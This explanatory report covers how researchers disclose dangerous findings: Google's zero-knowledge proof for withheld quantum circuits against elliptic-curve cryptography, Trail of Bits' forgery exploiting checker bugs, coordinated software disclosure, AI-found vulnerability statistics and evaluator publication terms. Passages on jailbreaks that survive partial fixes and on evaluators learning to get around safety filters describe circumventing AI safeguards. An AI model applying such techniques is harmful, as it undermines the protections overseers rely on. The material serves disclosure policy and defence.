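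1. Ruth picks a new random number, 10, and sends the remainder of 5¹⁰, which is 9.
2. Daniel tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Ruth sends him the 10. He checks that 5¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 9.
4. If it lands tails, she sends the sum of the random number and the secret, which is 16. He checks that 5¹⁶ leaves the same remainder as 9 × 8. Both leave 3.

The check in step 4 works because 5¹⁶ equals 5¹⁰ × 5⁶. Sums above 21 wrap round, starting again from zero like hours on a clock, so every sum is equally likely whatever the secret is.

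An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer for heads or an answer for tails, but not both, because the difference between the two answers is the secret. She therefore fails half the time, and her chance of passing all 20 rounds is about one in a million. Ruth needs a new random number for each round. If she used the same one for both answers, Daniel could subtract 10 from 16 and learn that the secret is 6.

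Daniel learns nothing else because he could have written the whole exchange himself. He could decide how the coin would land, choose the final answer and work backwards to a first message that fits. His invented record would look just like a real one. The real exchange convinces him only because he knows Ruth sent her first message before he tossed the coin.

To make a proof that anyone can check later, the prover replaces the coin with a hash function. Her software hashes her first messages and reads the tosses from the digest, so she can't choose them directly. Cryptographers call this the Fiat-Shamir method. She can still change her first messages and retry if she dislikes the tosses, so the proof needs enough rounds to make retrying impractical.

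More elaborate versions can prove that a computer program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, anyone can confirm that the program produced it, but nobody can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine does this by imitating a simple processor and proving each step it takes.

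### Google's withheld circuits

In March 2026, Google used such a machine when it announced a way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer computing resources. This widely used form of public-key cryptography relies on a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Finding the private key from the public key is a form of the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm could solve on a large enough quantum computer.

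Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, gave figures in logical qubits and Toffoli gates for two versions of the attack on secp256k1, the curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory that stays reliable because error correction spreads it over many physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations whose number largely determines how long the attack takes.

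| Version | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Estimated running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest qubits | Up to 1,200 | Up to 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Fewest gates | Up to 1,450 | Up to 70 million | 18 minutes |

They estimated that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. An attacker could do half the work before seeing a public key, leaving about 9 or 12 minutes of work once the key is visible. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to break the key and redirect the money first.

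Google's team had normally published its circuits, the exact lists of operations for a quantum computer, but this time it withheld them. Babbush and colleagues worried that someone could use the details to build an attack, and that the systems at risk would take unusually long to fix. Still, they thought defenders needed estimates of the computing resources an attack would require, because people who believe an attack is far off may delay preparing for it. They also worried that unsupported estimates could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on that confidence. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to let them issue a credible warning without revealing the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to do something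 similar.

### The test on 9,024 inputs

Point addition is the most resource-intensive part of the attack, and the full algorithm repeats it 28 times. Google proved that it had one circuit for this step with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Each of the 28 additions also needs about 197,000 gates to look up values in a table, so the first circuit uses 28 × 2,897,000, or about 81 million gates, and the second uses about 64 million. Sixteen extra qubits control the lookups. The results fit within the limits that Google announced.

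Inside the virtual machine, a checking program did the following:

1. It read the secret circuit and published its SHA-256 digest, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pairs of points to add.
3. It simulated the circuit on every pair, which an ordinary computer can do for this kind of circuit, and checked each answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the limits.

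Google generated the test inputs from the circuit, which is another use of the Fiat-Shamir method. It couldn't pick inputs on which the circuit happened to work, because any change to the circuit would produce a different set.

The test can show that a circuit is nearly always right, but not that it is always right. If a circuit gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 2¹³⁰, which is too small to overcome by retrying. If it is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, the chance is 0.999⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 8,300. Someone with such a circuit could keep retrying with harmless changes, such as adding two operations that cancel out, and would pass after about 8,300 attempts on average. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that a circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, but only weak evidence that it is right on at least 99.9%.

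This is accurate enough for the attack because Shor's algorithm can still succeed when a small share of its values are wrong. But Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that Google didn't fully explain how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition were wrong on 1% of inputs, up to 28% of the final values could be wrong, and an attacker might have to run the algorithm more than once.

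Symbolic Software, a cryptography company, had other reservations. The proof covers one step of the attack, so readers have to rely on known techniques for the rest. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Outsiders can check the claim Google chose to prove, but they can't study the circuit for improvements or mistakes.

The proof also relies on elliptic curves itself. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledged.

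### How Trail of Bits forged a proof

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits used bugs it had found in the program that checked the circuits to produce a proof that looked better than Google's. It did this without a quantum breakthrough or a quantum computer.

Each operation in the secret circuit was supposed to have a type numbered from 0 to 17, but the program didn't check this. Trail of Bits found that certain invalid numbers made the program carry out an operation without adding it to the gate count. A circuit could therefore use any number of Toffoli gates without having them counted.

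The second bug allowed irreversible operations. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so its output always determines its input, and this makes it hard to clear memory for reuse. The program did not check that a Toffoli gate's two inputs and its output were different qubits. By using one qubit for all three, Trail of Bits could set it to zero whatever it held before, which no real Toffoli gate can do. Trail of Bits could then build the circuit from ordinary, irreversible logic.

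Google's original verification software accepted the forged proof that the circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Any expert would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but the first bug let a forger choose a believable number instead.

Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues note the repair in the revised version of their paper. The bugs didn't affect Google's own circuits or estimates, but for about two weeks, readers of the proof had no mathematical way to tell an honest claim from a false one. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind shows that a particular program accepted a secret input, but the program itself may be wrong. Trail of Bits wrote that such systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. It found the bugs because Google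 had published the checking program and clear instructions for using it.

### The rediscovery two months later

On 1 June 2026, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published comparable circuits, with a full description and code. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

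| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 claimed, 6.0 million used |

The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a kind of division, which circuits usually carry out with Euclid's method for finding common factors. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's method and stores a compact list of the steps, then replays the list on a second pair of numbers to get the result. This saves memory because the circuit doesn't have to hold all the numbers at once.

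Google had helped to give this away. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the more efficient attack, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that four months before the proof, the team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that also depended on multiplication. That paper described a new way to multiply with less memory. Gidney knew that anyone who read the earlier work could combine the two, and Schrottenloher did. To hide the circuits properly, Google would also have had to hide the earlier technique and anything else that pointed to it.

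Schrottenloher declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy in detail, saying only that his paper followed earlier work in making its results fully reproducible.

### Gidney's objections and Google's reasons

Gidney had wanted to publish the circuits, but others objected that this might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise, and he enjoyed making it. After Schrottenloher's paper appeared, he gave three reasons not to use the method again.

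Gidney's first concern is that announcing a secret solution makes people curious. Quantum computing is such a small field that he thinks wide publicity could increase the number of people working on one problem a hundredfold. Google's paper led directly to a public contest to find more efficient circuits. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* that the entrants, including AI agents and at least one teenager, kept improving on the published designs.

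Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A commenter on Aaronson's post gave a closer comparison from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on an encryption product but withheld the details, and someone else worked them out within a week.

The third problem is that a public proof identifies someone with a valuable secret, and a criminal or a government could threaten them until they reveal it. Gidney thinks taking this risk would be foolish if suitable quantum computers already existed.

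He concluded that the benefits were negligible and the costs were many: "We should just publish openly."

Google's main reason for secrecy was to keep the circuits from attackers. To help, the secret had to last until vulnerable systems had switched to safer encryption, which Google aims to do for its own systems by 2029, but it lasted only about two months. Attackers couldn't have used the circuits during that time anyway, since Ivezic puts the highest publicly reported number of logical qubits in January 2026 at about 96, less than a tenth of what the attack needs.

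The warning to defenders seems to have been more successful. Symbolic Software began advising all its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems, despite its doubts about the evidence. But Google could have given the same warning by publishing the circuits. That would also have answered the worry about unsupported estimates, because outsiders could have checked the circuits directly instead of trusting a complicated checking program.

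Gidney's first two objections apply to any announcement of a better attack that leaves out the method, even one without a proof. A proof strengthens both objections by confirming that the better attack exists. They make a strong case against announcing a result while withholding the method, but they don't rule out saying nothing. Silence would have avoided all three problems, but it would have left defenders with estimates that Google knew were too high.

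Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, had considered staying silent about the result. When he heard about it, he thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish. The cryptography and security experts he respected most disagreed with the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions and that the answer was to publish.

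It's hard to say how long this kind of secret would usually last, because Aaronson had never seen a new mathematical result announced this way. Google's earlier paper gave Schrottenloher an unusual advantage. A finding without such a forerunner might stay hidden longer, although Gidney would not have expected his secret to last in any case. Open publication looks like the better choice for an attack that needs a machine nobody has. That could be different for a method that works on ordinary computers today, because even a two-month delay might give defenders time to prepare.

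### What Ruth could prove to Daniel

Ruth's method is of that second kind, and she could avoid most of Gidney's objections by proving things only to Daniel. The difficulty is the amount of computation, because a virtual machine would have to prove every step of a training run. A few hundred dollars buys very roughly 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as Google's circuits performed in their 9,024 tests.

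A demonstration is more practical. Daniel could bring a set of difficult tasks that Ruth has never seen, and she could run her model on them in front of him, using a laptop with no network connection. If a small model solved them, he would have good evidence that she had improved it. He would still have to take her word that the training was cheap, and he would need someone to check that a larger model wasn't hidden on the laptop.

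She could give him the digest of her half page at the same meeting, so that she couldn't later change what she claimed to have done. These steps could only help Daniel decide whether to ask for the method itself, which he needs to build a defence.

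## Reporting a finding to those who can act on it

Once Daniel believes that Ruth's method works, they have to decide who else should hear about it. The standard procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes it once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

### The six steps

The procedure is easiest to follow with an ordinary software flaw. Suppose Ruth finds a bug in a free program that she uses to read data files. Someone could exploit the bug by building a file that takes over any computer that opens it. A few volunteers maintain the program.

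1. Ruth looks for the right recipient. Many projects publish a private address for security reports. She avoids the public bug tracker, where attackers could read her report as soon as the maintainers did. If nobody answers, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University may be able to reach someone.
2. She makes contact without giving details: "I have a security report about your file reader. Who should receive it, and how?"
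3. They agree on a channel, such as encrypted email or a private report on the site that hosts the code, and she confirms who will be reading it.
4. She sends the report, which lists the affected versions, explains what an attacker could do and includes a small file that triggers the bug.
5. They set an embargo, a period during which both sides keep the flaw private. They also agree on what would end it early, such as signs that attackers are already using the bug.
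6. The maintainers release a fix and tell users to install it. Ruth publishes the details then or somewhat later.

In step 2, as in her first call to Daniel, Ruth leaves out the details because she doesn't yet know who will receive them. Biosecurity specialists likewise ask people worried about a dangerous biological finding to leave sensitive details out of their first message. The specialists can then arrange a phone call or another secure channel. They would rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because someone was too nervous to write.

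A message with no details is easy to ignore, though, especially now that maintainers receive many poor bug reports written by AI. Ruth can make hers more credible without telling an attacker where to look by giving her name, linking to her earlier work and saying roughly how serious the problem is.

### Why 90 days, and why 45

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, describes the usual deadlines. Finders publish 90 days after discovering a flaw or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Many finders start the 90 days when they send the report, so maintainers get the full period.

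The maintainers need this time to reproduce the bug, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. The deadline also puts pressure on them, because without one a company could leave a flaw open for years while its customers assumed they were safe. But a strict deadline can cause harm if it expires when the fix is nearly ready. In 2015, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

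Users often take weeks to install an update, so the 45 days give them time to do so before the details are published. Attackers can work out what a patch fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the program, but a published explanation would spare them that effort. In the libjxl case, Anthropic published the details 48 days after the fix and 130 days after its report.

AI is making this second period less useful. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports Gartner's warning that the time between a patch and a working attack had collapsed. If an AI model can turn a patch into an attack within hours, withholding the explanation for 45 days mostly slows down attackers who don't have such a model.

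### When discovery outruns repair

The deadlines date from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of work. AI models now find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
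| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports and patched the bugs in 12%. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly, without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Some of these will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Among reports that needed a patch, the share patched is therefore higher than 12%.

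Maintainers still have a backlog. As of May 2026, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches, partly because most of the 90-day periods had just begun. It also acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The May and November percentages cover different sets of bugs, but they don't suggest that maintainers are catching up.

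Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a month and its one volunteer can fix two a month. After three months, the disclosure deadlines for the first 20 arrive, and the volunteer has fixed six of those flaws. If the finders keep to their deadlines, the other 14 become public without a patch.

The finder could extend the embargo, but someone else may discover the same flaw in the meantime. If the chance of an attacker finding it is 0.2% a day, the chance is about 16% over 90 days and about 30% over 180 days. If better AI models raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day figure is about 60%. Extensions are therefore most dangerous when AI has made flaws easy to find, which is also what makes maintainers ask for them.

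Reporting flaws more slowly would ease the load on volunteer maintainers, but the finder would hold a growing list of unreported flaws. Anthropic already has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't reported because of limited capacity. Anyone who stole that list could attack hundreds of projects.

Reducing the work that each report creates would probably help more. Finders can report the most dangerous flaws first, check for duplicates and send a tested patch with the report. A maintainer still has to review the patch, but that is usually quicker than writing one. Companies that fix their own code seem to manage better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and repairing code, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this largely to users not having to go through volunteers.

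### Project Glasswing's sharing rules

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

The partners' agreements limited what they could share. According to ITPro, Anthropic's plan to pass on findings itself suggested that partners could not publish theirs. Anthropic said that there had never been a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement, and that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality. They had good reason to, since a list of a bank's unpatched flaws would help anyone trying to steal from it.

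A flaw in one company's software is often a flaw in another's too. If a bank found a bug in a library that a hospital also used, the bank might have had to wait for Anthropic to warn the hospital. With thousands of findings, Anthropic could easily have become a bottleneck.

In May 2026, Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with security teams at other companies, government authorities, the press and the public. It said the programme had matured and it wanted key information to spread "for maximum defensive impact". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, also wrote a letter saying that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. The letter probably didn't prompt the change, since by Tech Brew's account it came shortly afterwards.

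The new terms mainly let each partner decide whom to warn, as people who find software vulnerabilities usually do. They didn't encourage partners to publish everything at once, and Tech Brew expected partners to follow the normal 90-day practice.

### Findings that nobody can patch

Ruth's bug in the file reader suits coordinated disclosure well because the program has known maintainers who can fix it, and users are safe once they install the new version. Her training method has no known maintainers, no one who can fix it, and no update that would make people safe.

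No patch exists for the method. It works on models that people have already downloaded, and the developers can't recall those copies. A developer might learn to train future models that resist it, but that could take years or prove impossible. A 90-day embargo would then end with the danger unchanged.

Even when a company can fix a weakness in its model, the fix is often partial. Suppose a jailbreak works on 80% of attempts, and new training cuts this to 5%. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The company may call the problem fixed, and Ruth may reasonably disagree. They should agree beforehand on how to measure a fix, or they will argue about whether the embargo has ended.

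One weakness may also affect many companies' models, because developers use similar designs, data and training methods. If Ruth tells only Daniel, only his laboratory can protect itself. If she tells ten developers and five people at each read the report, 50 more people know. Even if each person is 99% likely to keep the secret, the chance that all 50 do is only about 61%. In software, a coordination centre can pass one report to many affected companies. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement partly serves this purpose for its members, but many developers of freely available models don't belong to it.

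A general method has no single owner either. Daniel's laboratory didn't create the weakness that Ruth found, and it can't order anyone to respond. Some of the people best placed to reduce the harm run the hospitals and power companies whose networks criminals might attack with a strengthened model. These defenders need to know that attacks may become cheaper and more frequent, but they don't need instructions for using the method.

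Ruth could therefore split her report. A few developers would get the recipe so that they could test defences, a larger group would get her measurements of the danger, and network defenders would get a warning with practical advice. The embargo could end when someone publishes the method independently, when a defence works well enough on an agreed test, or on a fixed review date, rather than on a patch date. Even the warning would create an attention hazard, so she and Daniel should send it only if the recipients could act on it.

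Several researchers have argued for making outside reports a normal part of AI safety. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites Longpre and colleagues (2025) for the point that outsiders bring different expertise and methods and can expose a company's blind spots. That is a good reason for developers to accept reports from strangers like Ruth, provided they have someone with time to check them. Anthropic's experience with software suggests that checking could easily become the bottleneck for AI safety reports too.

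### What government institutes should share

Governments could warn one another, and several have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In early 2025, Thurnherr proposed how the British and American institutes should decide what to share with the others in their international network. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

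The proposal sorts information that would be useful to share into three groups, based on whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse it.

| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, forecasts of dangerous capabilities, detailed test methods, results for models already released |
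| Hold back from the network | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, weights, private datasets, algorithmic secrets, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies |

An institute might still share something from the last group with one trusted ally. Thurnherr's concern is partly commercial. If an institute passed a company's secrets to a dozen governments and one government leaked them, the company might stop cooperating. An institute with no power to compel cooperation would then know less than before.

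Sharing also has less obvious drawbacks. If every institute adopts the same test, they may all miss the same danger, so some duplication of effort is useful. A research plan is also harder to change after several countries have adopted it.

Under this scheme, the British institute would keep Ruth's recipe to itself or share it with one ally. It might tell the wider network that a cheap method could soon increase cyberattacks, but it would first consider whether that forecast would help an attacker. The categories are broad, and Thurnherr expects them to need frequent revision. For example, a two-line result and a 60-page account of how testers obtained it are both evaluation results, but they carry very different risks.

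### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies also let outside evaluators examine their systems. Evaluators may find something alarming that the company would prefer to keep private, so their contracts have to specify who controls publication.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in private talks, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They also worried that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people stationed at one company from working at another at the same time.

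Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can retrain a model and study its safety filters may learn how to get around them, and that those who review several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, records of every file an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. Redaction is harder to get right, because what a company considers its most valuable secret may be what readers need to judge the risk.

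Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

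METR's publication terms can differ between projects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had to approve the release of any non-public information. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also wrote that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact didn't stop METR from publishing this unwelcome conclusion, though one case isn't enough to tell how the company would treat a much more damaging finding.

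OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people working at OpenAI for four months.

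*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule for conversations is stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken remarks, but it also gives the company a near-veto over publishing facts that nobody wrote down.

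Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI gave its evaluators, but both companies kept some control over what the public can read. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

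The right to disclose a redaction is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what it was. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't enough while the science is so young. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because they largely agree on how to check them, but AI evaluators don't yet have such rules.

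### Confidential routes for employees and outsiders

An employee who finds a danger that managers seem to be ignoring has a harder choice than Ruth, because they could lose their job for reporting it. The recent dismissals at OpenAI may have reminded its staff of that risk.

Some reporting routes are written into law. When California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, it protected certain safety staff who told the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate about a serious danger. It also required large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Laws and reporting channels can change quickly, so employees should check with a lawyer that a route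 still operates and covers their case before they rely on it.

Companies' own whistleblowing policies can be hard to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic about whistleblowing. Anthropic referred it to a public web page and said it expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic*, 2025). An internal channel is of little use to employees who don't know who will read their report or what will happen next.

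*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests better reporting channels for a hypothetical US government project to build very powerful AI, though much of the proposal would suit a company. Staff could raise a concern through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the concern, not just record it. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than a "substantial and specific danger".

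Urgent warnings would have a separate channel, modelled on a system that the US government created in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could matter if engineers discovered a dangerous ability during a training run, when waiting for a monthly committee meeting would take too long.

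Independent researchers like Ruth usually have to rely on a company's security contact, a government institute or a specialist they trust. At least one funder's biosecurity team has accepted anonymous messages through a short web form, again asking people to leave out sensitive details. Anonymity protects only the person who reports. If Ruth sent her half page through such a form, everyone with access to its inbox could learn her method, even if nobody learned her name.

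## Secrecy and openness: the arguments and the evidence

Suppose Daniel's laboratory tests Ruth's method and confirms it works, but can't find a defence against it. Ruth thinks they should tell nobody else. One of her collaborators wants to publish, because more people would then look for a defence. Physicists had much the same argument in 1939, and AI safety researchers have had it for years.

### MIRI's case for withholding

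In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly chose to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

MIRI's main reason for secrecy was that it couldn't predict where its ideas would lead. It was working on basic theory that might help people control very capable AI, and it illustrated the possible outcomes with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by giving an upper and a lower limit for each answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an idea like this wouldn't help anyone build more powerful AI. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats on its own, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning systems that can. MIRI thought a good theory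 of AI control might resemble either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

MIRI also thought the policy would help its staff think. Researchers said they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process. This is weak evidence, since people at a retreat also have fewer distractions. But it makes sense that people will have fewer ideas if they must judge each idea's dangers before mentioning it to a colleague.

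MIRI listed five drawbacks of secrecy. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing new researchers, and more trouble raising money from donors who couldn't see its work. It would get less feedback from visitors and other institutions, and outside researchers wouldn't benefit from its insights. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial, though it wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders.

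Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the private research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other work was still private by default. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, so this default now matters less.

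The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious theoretical projects often fail when done openly too. But outside researchers can't study the unpublished work to see which of Soares's explanations is right, and some may unknowingly repeat that work.

### Stricter rules for AI safety researchers

Some AI safety researchers want the whole field to be at least as cautious as MIRI. They see safety as a race to learn how to control very capable AI before anyone builds it. Far more people work on making AI more capable, and they have much more money, so a published idea will usually help them more than it helps safety researchers. On this view, safety researchers shouldn't even draw attention to useful ideas that are already public. They should share their work privately with people they trust, or keep quiet if they can't do that safely.

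The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that AI companies gain more from publication than safety researchers do. A large AI company can already share ideas among hundreds of employees, but safety researchers at universities and small nonprofits depend on public papers and forums to learn from one another. If everybody stopped publishing, safety researchers might lose more. People who favour silence accept that it would make safety research harder, but think the current habit of publishing is worse.

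A milder proposal concerns secrets learned from someone else. Suppose Ruth tells Daniel about her method and he decides it is harmless. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argues that he should still keep it secret. Researchers disagree widely about what makes AI dangerous, and nobody knows who is right. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, something dangerous will eventually get out, or people will confide only in those who agree with them.

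Under this proposal, Daniel could still speak freely about anything he already knew or later discovered for himself. Without this exception, anyone could silence him on a subject by mentioning it to him. The exception is hard to apply, because Ruth's remark might steer his research towards the same discovery without his noticing. One commenter suggested that Ruth's request should bind Daniel only until the date he would have found the method on his own, though he would have to guess that date.

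### Errors that secrecy protects

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued for openness in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about military technology in peacetime. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project the critic has to persuade the managers whom the correction would embarrass, and the dispute usually becomes political.

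Kantrowitz thought that secrecy also corrupts an organisation gradually, as people learn to use it to hide waste or defeat rivals. He believed that wartime secrecy could work for a short time because new organisations recruit people who haven't learned these habits.

One of Kantrowitz's examples was the US National Security Agency's (NSA) objection to public research on cryptography. The agency feared that a few mathematicians without access to its secrets would publish techniques that foreign secret agencies had missed. He replied that if foreign agencies could miss these techniques, the NSA could too.

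Secrecy doesn't always hold research back, though. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, more than a decade before academics published it. By then the agency had worked in secret for over 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline. Private companies also develop products in secret, although their customers eventually discover many of the mistakes. Kantrowitz offered few examples of decline, and acknowledged that researchers like him start with a bias towards openness.

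His point about errors is more convincing. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's circuit-checking program because Google had published it. Kantrowitz also proposed a sensible compromise for the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. The government would keep the designs of particular decoys secret but pay for separate, public research on how to tell decoys from warheads. Outsiders could then judge whether missile defence was likely to work.

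### What newcomers and outsiders can't judge

Secrecy can also make a field difficult to enter. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, have criticised how its biosecurity specialists handle sensitive information. Newcomers have to learn which topics are dangerous to discuss, but experienced people disagree about this, and explaining why an idea is dangerous can spread it. The critics say newcomers therefore defer to senior people without knowing their reasons, and also tend to settle on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light.

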